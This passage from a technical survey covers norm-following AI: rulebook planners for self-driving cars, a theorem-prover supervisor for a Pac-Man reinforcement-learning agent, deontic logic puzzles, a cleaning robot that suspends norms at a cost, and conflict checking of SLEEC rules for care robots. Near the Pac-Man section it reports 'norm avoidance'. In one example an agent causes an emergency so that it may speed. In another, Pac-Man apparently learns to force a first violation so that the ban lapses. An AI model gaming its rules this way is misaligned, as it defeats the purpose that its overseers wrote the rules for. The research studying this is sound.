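In a more detailed test, the car was due to turn left at a busy junction while an ambulance approached from behind. The car moved aside, returned to its lane and started to cross. Then a driver who had seemed to be waiting pulled out, and the car braked hard and followed the other vehicle. The planner did not predict this because it assumes that all other road users keep their current velocity.

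The car made a new plan every 0.2 seconds of simulated time, but each plan took nearly 0.4 seconds to compute on a workstation. The planner would have to be about twice as fast to replan this often in a real car. Halder and colleagues haven't yet tested it in one.

Their tests also treat a collision as yes or no, so if the car can't avoid a crash, the collision rule gives it no reason to brake first. They note that a designer could use more bands.

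### When other people's reactions are uncertain

A rulebook compares outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn's extension gives each rule r a way of measuring risk, ρ, and a threshold, γ. The planner then replaces the violation with

r_risk = max(ρ − γ, 0),

so any risk up to the threshold counts as full compliance. The risk can be the average violation, the worst case, or the level that the violation stays within with a chosen probability.

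In the paper's example, a car drives at 15 meters per second toward pedestrians on the sidewalk, 25 meters ahead. If it slows down, some of them may think it is letting them cross. The collision rule uses the square of the speed at impact:

| Action | Chance that someone steps out | Speed² at impact | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
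| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, but move over 1 meter | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely. The rule about collisions ranks first, and staying in lane ranks second. Keeping traffic flowing and keeping passengers comfortable rank below both, but are not ranked relative to each other.

If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going, because this breaks no other rule. With a stricter limit, it moves over if the lane rule allows at least one meter of deviation, and otherwise it brakes to a stop. Slowing down gently is best if the designer considers the worst case, accepts a value between 175 and 225, and allows less than a meter of deviation from the lane. With these settings, the designer tolerates an impact at 13 meters per second, or about 48 km/h.

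Moving over looks attractive partly because the example has no oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road.

The probabilities are invented, and the paper reports no computation times. It proves that the comparison is never circular, so a car can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Existing planning algorithms for rulebooks can handle the extension only when the risk is an average and violations add up along the route.

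### Can a tiny breach count for too much?

Critics of strict priority object that it ranks even a trivial violation of an important rule as worse than a serious violation of a lesser one. Suppose the blocked car could squeeze past both trucks with one wheel on an empty sidewalk for 0.2 seconds. Under the classes of Reyes Castro and colleagues, this maneuver's levels would be (0.2, 0, 0). The planner would instead choose to drive toward oncoming traffic for 14 seconds, at (0, 0, 34), although most drivers would probably use the sidewalk.

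The twelve rules of Halder and colleagues have a similar problem. Staying in lane ranks above giving way at a junction, so as long as the car kept a safe distance, it would enter the junction without giving way rather than drift slightly out of its lane.

Halder and colleagues raise the objection and offer the bands as a remedy. Without bands, a route with a violation of 3.005 is preferred to one with a violation of 3.006, however badly it breaks the lower-priority rules. With bands, the two violations usually count as equal, so the choice depends on the lower-priority rules. But band 0 contains only full compliance, so the wheel on the sidewalk still counts as worse than no violation, and the bands help only when both routes break the more important rule.

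Wongpiromsarn's thresholds handle the remaining case. If the sidewalk rule has a tolerance of 0.5 seconds, putting a wheel on the sidewalk that briefly doesn't count as a violation, so the car can squeeze past. But all routes within every threshold rank equally, so the planner may choose one that uses the sidewalk for that half second even when the road is clear. A designer could fix this by adding a second copy of the rule, without the tolerance, at the bottom of the priority order.

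It might seem simpler to ignore small differences whenever the planner compares two routes, but this can lead to the circular preferences that Wongpiromsarn's proof rules out:

| Route | Seconds on the sidewalk | Seconds in the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 |
| C | 0.8 | 6 |

If the planner ignores differences of up to 0.5 seconds on the sidewalk, B beats A and C beats B, because each spends less time in the oncoming lane. But A beats C, because C spends 0.8 seconds longer on the sidewalk. Fixed bands and thresholds avoid this cycle because they score each route independently of the others.

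The other reply is to group rules. If the designer moves the sidewalk rule into the third class with a weight of 100, putting the wheel on the sidewalk carries a penalty of 20, against 34 for staying out, so the planner uses the sidewalk. Half a second on the sidewalk would carry a penalty of 50, so the planner would stay out. Both choices are sensible, but somebody has to decide that a second on the sidewalk is as bad as ten line crossings. Strict priority was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary, and it still does for rules in different classes. Grouping therefore works best if designers group only rules they would be willing to trade against each other.

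## A Pac-Man player supervised by a rule reasoner

The motion planners above work out a route from a description of how the car moves. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Researchers usually describe its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each action. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The program learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state. In Q-learning, a common method, it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. Later rewards usually count for less. After training, the program takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

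Designers can teach such an agent a norm by punishing violations during training. But they have to retrain it whenever the norm changes, and nobody can tell from the learned numbers alone whether the agent will comply. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate program that checks the trained agent's options against written norms before each move, without changing the agent.

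The supervisor was tested on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man gains 10 points for each of the 97 food pellets in a maze, loses 1 point per time step, gains 500 for finishing the pellets, and loses 500 if one of two randomly moving ghosts catches it. After Pac-Man eats one of two "power pellets", the ghosts are scared for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370.

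### Checking one move

The supervisor uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, a deontic logic whose rules can have exceptions. The vegan norm doesn't mention any moves, so the program also needs rules about what counts as eating a ghost. Slightly simplified, the rules look like this:

```
vegan:  normally, must not eat(ghost)
north:  if scared(ghost)
        and the ghost is at most one step from the cell to the north
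        and must not eat(ghost)
        then normally, must not go(north)
```

Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor that runs from west to east, with a scared ghost two cells to the east. The program then makes one decision as follows:

1. The game reports where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which ghosts are scared, and which moves are possible, here East, West and Stop.
2. A translator turns this into facts and generates the rules that matter in this position.
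3. The theorem prover derives that Pac-Man must not go East. That move would take it next to the ghost, which might step into the same cell. The designers treat any move that could end in eating a ghost as if it did.
4. The supervisor removes East from the list.
5. The policy picks whichever of West and Stop has the higher Q.

This took the theorem prover 1.1 milliseconds on average in later tests. An agent trained to eat ghosts may give East by far the highest Q-value, but the policy cannot select it.

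### When every move breaks the ban

In one position from the tests, a scared ghost is immediately east of Pac-Man, and another is around the corner to the northwest. Pac-Man's only available moves are East, West and Stop. The first ghost rules out East and Stop, and the second rules out West.

The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it adds the assumption that the move is obligatory, runs the theorem prover again, and computes

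score = (rules applied) − (rules defeated).

Assuming that Pac-Man must go West defeats the rule against West and leaves the rules against East and Stop in force. Not counting rules that apply whatever Pac-Man does, West scores 2 − 1 = 1. East and Stop score the same, so the supervisor passes all three moves to the policy.

The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others. Like the score in ν-BDI, it gives every violation the same importance. It also doesn't account for how likely a ghost is to end up in Pac-Man's cell. A policy that has learned to eat ghosts then breaks the tie, so it is likely to pick the move with the best chance of eating one.

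The supervisor logs each case in which no move complies. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) used these logs to identify two situations that cause this. Either Pac-Man is caught between two scared ghosts, or one ghost blocks the only way out of a dead end. They argue in a proof that there are no others, since two ghosts can't block a junction with three or four exits. But by the distance rule above, a ghost diagonally across from Pac-Man can block two exits at once, so the proof holds only where the maze has no open two-by-two squares.

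Pac-Man can also eat a ghost without breaking any rule. If it reaches a power pellet at the same moment as a ghost, the game first makes the ghost scared, and Pac-Man then eats it. The ban doesn't apply when Pac-Man chooses the move, because the ghost isn't scared yet.

### From 100 games to 1,000

The 2021 tests used batches of 100 games. For the 2022 article, Neufeld and colleagues trained the agent for longer (250 games instead of 100) and ran batches of 1,000. These are the main results for the policy that had learned to eat ghosts:

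| Norms | Games | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| Vegan | 100 | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0 |
| None | 1,000 | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 1.74 |
| Vegan | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
| Vegan, no power pellets | 1,000 | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0 |
| Vegan, no entry near power pellets | 1,000 | 0% | −175.0 | 0 |

The supervisor prevented nearly all the ghost-eating without reducing the number of wins. The 2021 article reported full compliance in this test, but Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in the longer one. An agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained in 2019 to follow the same norm ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games. The supervisor's advantage is therefore that people can read and edit its norms, not that it produces fewer violations.

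The last two rows show attempts to prevent the violations altogether. Ghosts are never scared if Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, so an extra norm banned it from the power pellets' cells. Pac-Man could still have won, since only the food pellets count toward a win. But the policy hadn't learned that these cells were off limits. It kept choosing to move through them, the supervisor kept removing that move, and the next best choice was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost caught it. The broader ban also covered cells with food pellets, which made winning impossible.

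As with BOID's social agent, the norms always come first, whatever the agent loses by following them. The supervisor also looks only one move ahead, so it can't keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where two ghosts are about to trap it.

### Compliance as a second thing to learn

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the same theorem prover during training. Whenever the prover shows that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent incurs a penalty of 1. The agent learns two sets of Q-values, one for points and one for penalties. It either combines them in a weighted sum or first keeps the actions with the lowest expected penalty and then chooses the one with the most points.

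The test used a tiny maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000:

| Training | Supervisor during play | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | no | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Points only | yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Points and penalties | no | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Points and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

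Here, unlike in the large maze, the agent played much worse with the supervisor alone. With training alone, it ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Combining the two gave the best results, and the agent ate only one ghost, in an accident with the power pellet. Neufeld compares the supervised agent without this training to a car that drives up to a private road, finds that it may not enter, and has to turn back. A car that had already learned about the ban would have taken another route from the start.

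The weighted sum and the lexicographic order led to the same policy, so the test can't show which is better. Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as compliant, because doubling it doubles every policy's total penalty. The size therefore doesn't matter for the lexicographic agent, but for the weighted agent the penalty must still be large enough, relative to the weight, to outweigh the 200 points for a ghost.

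### Chisholm's puzzle

A single fixed penalty causes trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, like the duty to pay a fine after boarding a train without a ticket. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic example in 1963. In a common version, a man called Jones is in this situation:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
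4. He doesn't go.

Most people find these statements consistent and conclude that Jones should at least not announce a visit. Standard deontic logic, the oldest formal system for obligations, can't represent them properly. It counts something as obligatory if it happens in every ideal world. The obvious translation is:

```
1.  O(go)
2.  O(go -> tell)
3.  not go -> O(not tell)
4.  not go
```

The logic lets a reasoner distribute an obligation over a conditional, so lines 1 and 2 give O(tell). Lines 3 and 4 give O(not tell). An axiom rules out opposite obligations, so the four lines are inconsistent together. The reasoner can then derive any statement, including that Jones ought to rob the neighbours.

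Rewriting the conditionals avoids the contradiction but makes one of the statements redundant. If line 2 becomes "go -> O(tell)", it follows from line 4 alone, because classical logic treats any conditional with a false condition as true. If line 3 becomes "O(not go -> not tell)", it follows from line 1, but so does "O(not go -> tell)". Jones goes in every ideal world, so the logic provides no useful guidance on what he should do if he stays at home.

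Defeasible deontic logic can handle such duties. In the 2022 article, Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still when it does so. This is a milder version of another puzzle, in which someone who commits murder ought at least to do it gently. In the position with the two ghosts, East and West now each break two norms and Stop breaks one, so the supervisor recommends only Stop.

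The learning agent loses this distinction. Neufeld gives an example with three actions, a, b and c. The agent ought to do a, and if it doesn't, it ought to do b. Since it can do only one thing at a time, the duty to do a implies a ban on both b and c. The penalty is the same for each, so the agent has no reason to prefer b to c.

A fixed penalty also can't distinguish conflicts the agent caused from those it didn't. When a stronger norm overrides a weaker one, the agent incurs no penalty for breaking the weaker one. Neufeld considers this right for a parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child, but not for an agent whose earlier choices led to the conflict.

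### Counting violations with weak constraints

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) encodes such puzzles in answer set programming. For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints discard any guess in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent skips an obligatory action or does a forbidden one. Each norm is a weak constraint that penalises answer sets that lack its obligation. A smaller penalty, at the lowest priority level, discourages obligations that no norm requires.

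They work out other puzzles in detail, but their method also covers Chisholm's. In standard ASP notation, where a minus sign means "not", it looks like this:

```
:~ -o(go).             [1@2, a]
:~ do(go), -o(tell).   [1@2, b]
:~ -do(go), -f(tell).  [1@2, c]
```

The solver can now compare everything Jones might do:

| What Jones does | Penalty on level 2 | With one fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells them | 0 | 0 |
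| Goes without telling them | 1 | 1 |
| Stays at home and says nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Stays at home but says he is coming | 2 | 1 |

If he can still go, the best answer set has him go and tell them. Once the program contains the fact that he doesn't go, the best answer set forbids him to tell them. The middle two rows tie, but a designer who thinks staying at home is worse can move the first norm to level 3.

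One drawback of the encoding is that an answer set can't contain an obligation that the agent doesn't fulfil. When Jones stays at home, his duty to go is therefore missing from the conclusions and appears only as a penalty of 1. To find out what Jones ought to have done, a user would have to look at the violated constraints.

One puzzle that Hatschka and colleagues do work out shows why designers should keep such duties separate from exceptions. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. A white fence inland still breaks the norm against fences, while a fence by the sea breaks no norm, whatever its colour. To get this result, they had to add the seaside condition to the norm about colour as well.

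They also replaced the theorem prover in the Pac-Man supervisor with their encoding. Over 1,000 games under the vegan norm, Pac-Man ate about 31 ghosts instead of 43, a difference that could be chance, and the average running time fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. For the vegetarian norm, which protects only the blue ghost, they compare their 0.001 blue ghosts eaten per game with 0.01 in the original. The 0.01 comes from the original's batch of 100 games, in which Pac-Man ate one blue ghost, but it ate none in the original's later 1,000 games.

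Another test combined three norms: never eat the blue ghost, don't eat the orange ghost unless you have already eaten a ghost, and stop for one move after eating a ghost. The first had priority over the other two. Pac-Man ate 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ghosts per game, which is consistent with that priority.

Even these simple norms needed many weak constraints. The method suits norms about single actions better than duties to maintain a state. For example, a duty to keep a child dry may require keeping the child indoors before it rains.

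### Suspending a norm at a price

An agent that plans ahead can consider such duties, provided it knows the probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, write each norm in temporal logic, give it a weight, and translate it into an automaton. They combine the automata with a Markov decision process, much as the minimum-violation planners combine automata with a map. At every time step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. The automaton of a suspended norm ignores that time step, and the agent pays the norm's weight. The total cost is

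cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t),

where the discount factor γ is 0.99, so each later step counts 1% less than the one before. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost.

The test was a simulated cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who wanders between them and makes a mess now and then. The robot has four norms:

- keep all rooms clean (weight 1);
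- don't get damaged (200);
- don't injure people or let them get injured (40,000);
- don't talk to people while they are talking (5).

With only the first norm, the robot can't always comply, because it has to recharge. It suspends the norm now and then so that it doesn't run out of power and have to suspend it forever. When there is a puddle that would damage it, the robot waits three steps for the water to evaporate, which brings a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 instead of 200.

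The broken glass case involves chance, because the person enters the room with a probability of 0.125 per step. Leaving the glass for even one step therefore has an expected penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up and accepts the damage to itself, a penalty of 200. With these weights, the robot would protect itself instead if the glass posed only a one-off injury risk below 0.5% (0.005 × 40,000 = 200), which a lexicographic order with people first would never allow.

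In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and there is an 80% chance that the call is still going on, so the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot warns the person and never cleans up.

This result depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.996, leaving the glass forever would carry a penalty of 250, and the robot would vacuum it up instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. Without discounting, though, breaking even a trivial norm forever would carry an infinite penalty.

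The four scenarios show that the calculation gives sensible answers with well-chosen weights, but the paper doesn't compare the robot with any other agent. The number of combinations of kept and suspended norms at each step also grows exponentially, from 16 with four norms to more than a million with twenty. The robot also needs all the probabilities in advance, unlike the Pac-Man supervisor.

### Later work on learned compliance

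In 2022, the Vienna researchers argued that temporal logic can't properly express a duty that depends on a violation, but they have since moved towards using it. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapt a technique from safe reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for meeting conditions in temporal logic. In their version, the agent minimises penalties for violations instead. They report case studies in which this captures contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and norms about time. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, stays with the theorem prover and adds violation counting, which lets agents learn from a wider range of norms.

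Benoît Alcaraz's thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), addresses whose norms an agent should learn. In its design, π-NoCCHIO, a set of advisors represents stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. The advisors exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation, including arguments for and against an exception. A symbolic reasoner decides which arguments stand, and the learning agent uses the result in training. Because writing all these arguments by hand would take too long, Alcaraz also designed an algorithm that extracts them from data. He compared its accuracy with that of a standard classifier on several datasets, and he tracked the agents' rewards and violations as they trained in simulated taxi environments.

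The thesis also covers what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent exploits loopholes in its norms instead of following them. For example, a learning agent that may speed in an emergency could learn to cause one so that it can speed. It would break no rule about speed, so counting violations wouldn't reveal the problem. His test scenarios vary whether the agent or something else makes the norm inapplicable, and whether the agent could have reached its goal while fully complying.

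Neufeld and colleagues had suspected something similar in Pac-Man. In one of their 2022 tests, the vegan norm lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. Over 1,000 games, the agent broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. They suggest that the points for the extra ghosts taught the agent to get into positions where it could not avoid eating the first one. The ordinary vegan test had at most 43 violations, so the increase could also be chance. They propose withholding any points the agent gains by breaking a norm.

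## A care robot whose rules are checked before use

Pac-Man is already trapped by the time the supervisor detects that no move complies. That may be too late for a robot that looks after somebody at home. Researchers in York, Toronto and elsewhere therefore look for conflicts while the people who wrote the rules can still change them. Curtailment, by contrast, narrows norms in a running system.

SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues illustrate them in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) with ALMI, a mobile robot with an arm. ALMI helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and it can call for help if it finds the person on the floor.

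### When, then, unless

A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response, an optional deadline and any number of exceptions, called defeaters, that start with "unless". A privacy rule quoted in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) looks roughly like this in the rule language:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain
  unless undressed then RefuseAndExplain
  unless highlyDistressed then OpenCurtain
```

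Capitalised names are events, which happen at a particular moment. Lower-case names are measures, which the robot can look up at any time. If several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one, so it opens the curtains for someone who is both undressed and highly distressed. The order of the exceptions therefore ranks relief from distress above privacy, and privacy above the user's request.

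Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users write the rules together. They start from a principle such as autonomy and look for a proxy the robot can detect, such as whether the person agrees to a call for help. If the robot can't detect this, the designers have to add the ability or change the rule. Calinescu and colleagues accept that the group may find no workable combination of rules and abilities, in which case nobody should build the robot.

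ALMI has these two rules for emergencies, slightly simplified:

```
smoke:  when SmokeAlarm then CallEmergency within 2 minutes
fall:   when PersonOnFloor then CallEmergency within 4 minutes
          unless not agrees
          then not CallEmergency within 4 minutes
```

### From two rules to a counterexample

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, built a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC that translates such rules into logic. A satisfiability checker then looks for a sequence of events that makes all the formulas true, or proves that none exists. The parts of the two rules that matter here become:

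- **smoke:** for every alarm a, there is a call c with a.time ≤ c.time ≤ a.time + 2;
- **fall:** for every fall f at which the person doesn't agree to a call, there is no call c with f.time ≤ c.time ≤ f.time + 4.

A day without falls or fires satisfies both formulas, so checking them together doesn't reveal a problem. The tool has to find a situation in which the robot has broken no rule so far but will break one whatever it does next. It looks for an event that must happen within a certain period but is forbidden throughout that period.

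Suppose the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at minute 1. The contradiction then takes three steps:

1. The smoke rule requires a call c between minutes 1 and 3.
2. The fall rule forbids any call between minutes 0 and 4.
3. Every moment from 1 to 3 also lies between 0 and 4, so there is no time left for c.

The tool adds the situation to the rules as a set of facts and runs the checker again. From the resulting proof, it works out which clauses the contradiction depends on, and it highlights those for the experts. In the tool's format, the diagnosis would look roughly like this:

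```
Situational conflict under situation:
  at time 0: PersonOnFloor
  at time 0: Measure(agrees = False)
  at time 1: SmokeAlarm
  at time 1: blocked_CallEmergency
For rule:
  smoke: when SmokeAlarm then CallEmergency within 2 minutes
Because of the following rule:
  fall:  ... unless not agrees
         then not CallEmergency within 4 minutes
```

It resembles the minimal unsolvable subsets of the rover's goals, but it also gives the circumstances in which the rules conflict.

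If the alarm goes off at minute 3 instead, the robot can call between minutes 4 and 5 and obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues write that the rules conflict if the alarm goes off within three minutes of the fall, but with the limits in their table, the rules conflict only if it goes off within two minutes.

They suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This works when the fall comes before the alarm, but not always when the alarm comes first. If the alarm goes off at minute 0 and the person falls and refuses help at minute 1, before the robot has called, the ban lasts until the deadline for the smoke rule has passed. A robot that always calls at once would avoid this, but the rule allows it two minutes. It might be better to define separate events for calling a medic and calling the fire brigade, because someone who refuses a medic hasn't refused the fire brigade.

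### Redundant rules and blocked purposes

To find out whether a rule is redundant, the tool checks whether the robot could break it while obeying all the others. If the checker proves that impossible, the other rules already guarantee compliance. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is undressed. Two other rules require it to give a signal immediately after the request and to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The 30-minute rule is then redundant, but it wouldn't be if the robot had 40 minutes after the signal. A redundant rule doesn't change what the robot does, but *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that it makes a changing set of rules harder to manage.

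Rules can also defeat the robot's purpose even when they are consistent. Suppose the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It can obey both rules, but it will leave no later than 25 minutes after the fall. If the designers want it to stay for at least 30 minutes, the rules are too restrictive. The tool detects this only if someone has written down that purpose.

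The experts can also list concerns, meaning things that should never happen. The tool then looks for a sequence of events in which the robot obeys every rule and a concern still arises. If it finds such a sequence, the rules are insufficient.

An older tool, SLEECVAL, compares rules in pairs, so it could miss a conflict among three rules like the one in the helicopter rescue. LEGOS-SLEEC checks all the rules together. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict between privacy and health monitoring. A patient restricts tracking while a system is monitoring the patient's vital signs outdoors. The system no longer has consent to continue, but stopping would defeat the monitoring goal, so the controller cannot satisfy both requirements.

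### Nine case studies

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine systems, including ALMI, a robot that helps people dress, a drone that looks for tree diseases and a program that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small groups. They first reviewed the rules by hand, then went through the tool's findings and decided which were real problems:

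| Problem | Real | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A rule conflicts with others whenever it applies | 0 | 0 |
| Rules conflict in some situations | 20 | 0 |
| A rule is redundant | 8 | 0 |
| The rules block a purpose | 2 | 0 |
| The rules don't prevent a concern | 38 | 6 |

The analysis took less than a minute for each system. The published totals for real problems differ. These figures add up to 68, but the abstract gives 62, and a later paper gives 40 for the same number of rules.

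The tool finds problems that careful people miss, since the groups had already reviewed their rules. More than half of the problems were gaps rather than conflicts, which may explain why the experts' most common repair was to add a rule (60% of repairs). But the study had no comparison group and doesn't show how many problems the tool missed. The people who judged the findings had also written the rules and were co-authors of the paper, although they hadn't developed the tool.

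*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), the later paper, tested shorter diagnoses. For one ALMI conflict, the old version listed 15 measures, while the new version listed only the three that the experts needed. All four participants were faster with the new version, but each used the two versions on different systems, and the new version also autocompleted what they typed. On the ALMI conflict, one person with the old version was faster than both people with the new one.

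### A language model explains the conflict

SLEECVAL's output is harder to read. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, give an example in which one rule requires a call within two minutes of a fall. Another forbids a call during those two minutes if the emergency level is low. The tool reports the conflict like this, where each "tock" is a unit of time:

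```
<DetectUserFallen, emergencyLevel.E1,
 emergencyLevel.E1, tock, ..., tock>
```

Their program, SLEEC-LLM, sends this trace to a language model together with the rules, their formal translation and a description of the robot. The model's output contains the conflicting rules, a scenario in which they conflict and two suggested repairs. The experts edit the rules and run SLEECVAL again, so formal checking still determines whether the conflict is gone.

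In a small study, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with four planted problems:

| Rules | Help from the model | Repaired | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | no | 2 of 4 | 25 min | 6 |
| ALMI | yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 min | 4 |
| Forest drone | no | 2 of 4 | 25 min | 8 |
| Forest drone | yes | 4 of 4 | 25 min | 6 |

Both groups used the model first and then worked on the other system without it. Practice should have made the second task easier, so the model's advantage is more impressive than if the order had been reversed. But with only two groups, a difference in ability or tiredness could explain much of that advantage. Participants also had some trouble with the syntax of the suggestions.

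The study counted a problem as solved when SLEECVAL no longer found it. Deleting the rule that requires a call after a fall would also count as a solution. The checker can reject a repair that leaves the rules in conflict, but it can't determine whether the repaired rules are what the experts want. A persuasive explanation may make the experts less likely to question whether they are.

### When the user refuses medicine

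Once a tool has found a conflict between rules, somebody has to decide which rule gives way. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, propose a way to divide this work between people and the robot. In their example, a robot reminds a user to take medicine and the user refuses. The user may be harmed if the robot respects the refusal, but preventing that harm may mean overriding the user's autonomy.

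Townsend and colleagues map the decision on a decision ladder, a diagram that psychologists use to break decisions into steps. On the way up, the robot notices the refusal and finds out whether the medicine is critical. They leave the top step, weighing the options against the goals, to people such as doctors, carers and patients. They ask these people to imagine that they don't know their own place in society, as the philosopher John Rawls proposed, so that they might turn out to be the patient. On the way down, the robot carries out the chosen option.

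The people at the top of the ladder make their choice in advance, and the robot follows the resulting rules:

| Medicine | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | urgent | Give it and call support within 1 minute |
| Critical | less urgent | Give it and call support within 2 hours |
| Not critical | fewer than 10 refusals | Don't give it, and count the refusal |
| Not critical | 10 refusals | Call support and reset the count |

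Despite the paper's title, the robot therefore doesn't negotiate with the user. The user's refusal triggers a rule, and other people take part again only if that rule requires the robot to call them. This makes the response fast and predictable, but the user can't present a reason that the rules don't cover. The rules also include no check of whether the user is capable of making the decision, and they don't specify how a robot should give insulin to someone who refuses it.

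The paper offers no evidence that the method leads to better decisions. The case is hypothetical, and Townsend and colleagues leave interviews with actual doctors, carers and patients to future work. They also acknowledge that the method can't guarantee that people will think of every exception.

The example contains translation errors that a conflict check wouldn't catch, because the formal rules are consistent with each other. In English, the rule for less urgent medicine requires the robot to wait two hours before giving it. The formal version only sets a deadline of two hours, so the robot may give it immediately. The English rule also covers medicine of moderate urgency, but the formal exception applies only when the urgency is low, so the robot would give moderately urgent medicine within a minute.

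### What the check leaves out

A checker works with the events and measures that people have defined, and these can be poor stand-ins for what matters. ALMI must wait at least four minutes before calling for help if the person on the floor doesn't agree to a call. An unconscious person can't agree, so unless the robot can distinguish silence from refusal, the rule delays the ambulance to protect the autonomy of someone who can't exercise it. The checker could find this problem if someone listed helping an unconscious person as a purpose, but anyone who thought of that would probably have written a better rule already.

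Even within the model, the check can miss conflicts. Feng and colleagues prove that every conflict their tool reports is real, but the tool doesn't search for conflicts in which no response is directly blocked.

The robot's software may also interpret a rule differently from the checker. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a program that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is running. Their robot supervises exercises in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient does too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already done so, it asks how the patient is, and if the patient has a physical problem, it stops the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues write that the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient. By the definition that Calinescu and colleagues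 use, the exception for physical problems applies even if the robot hasn't yet encouraged the patient, so the robot would stop an injured patient's session without encouraging them first. De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software, outside the rules.

They tested the program in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it enforced the rules with negligible delay. Such a program can make sure that the robot calls the nurse, but not that the nurse comes. In the rule language, the robot fulfils a duty to call support as soon as it calls, even if nobody answers. Designers can at least plan for this, because the language lets them add a fallback:

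```
when SupportCalled then SupportAnswers within 2 minutes
  otherwise CallAmbulance within 1 minute
```

They still have to choose the figure of two minutes, which may be far too long when someone has stopped breathing and needlessly short when someone has repeatedly refused a vitamin tablet.

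## Language-model agents given impossible or contradictory instructions

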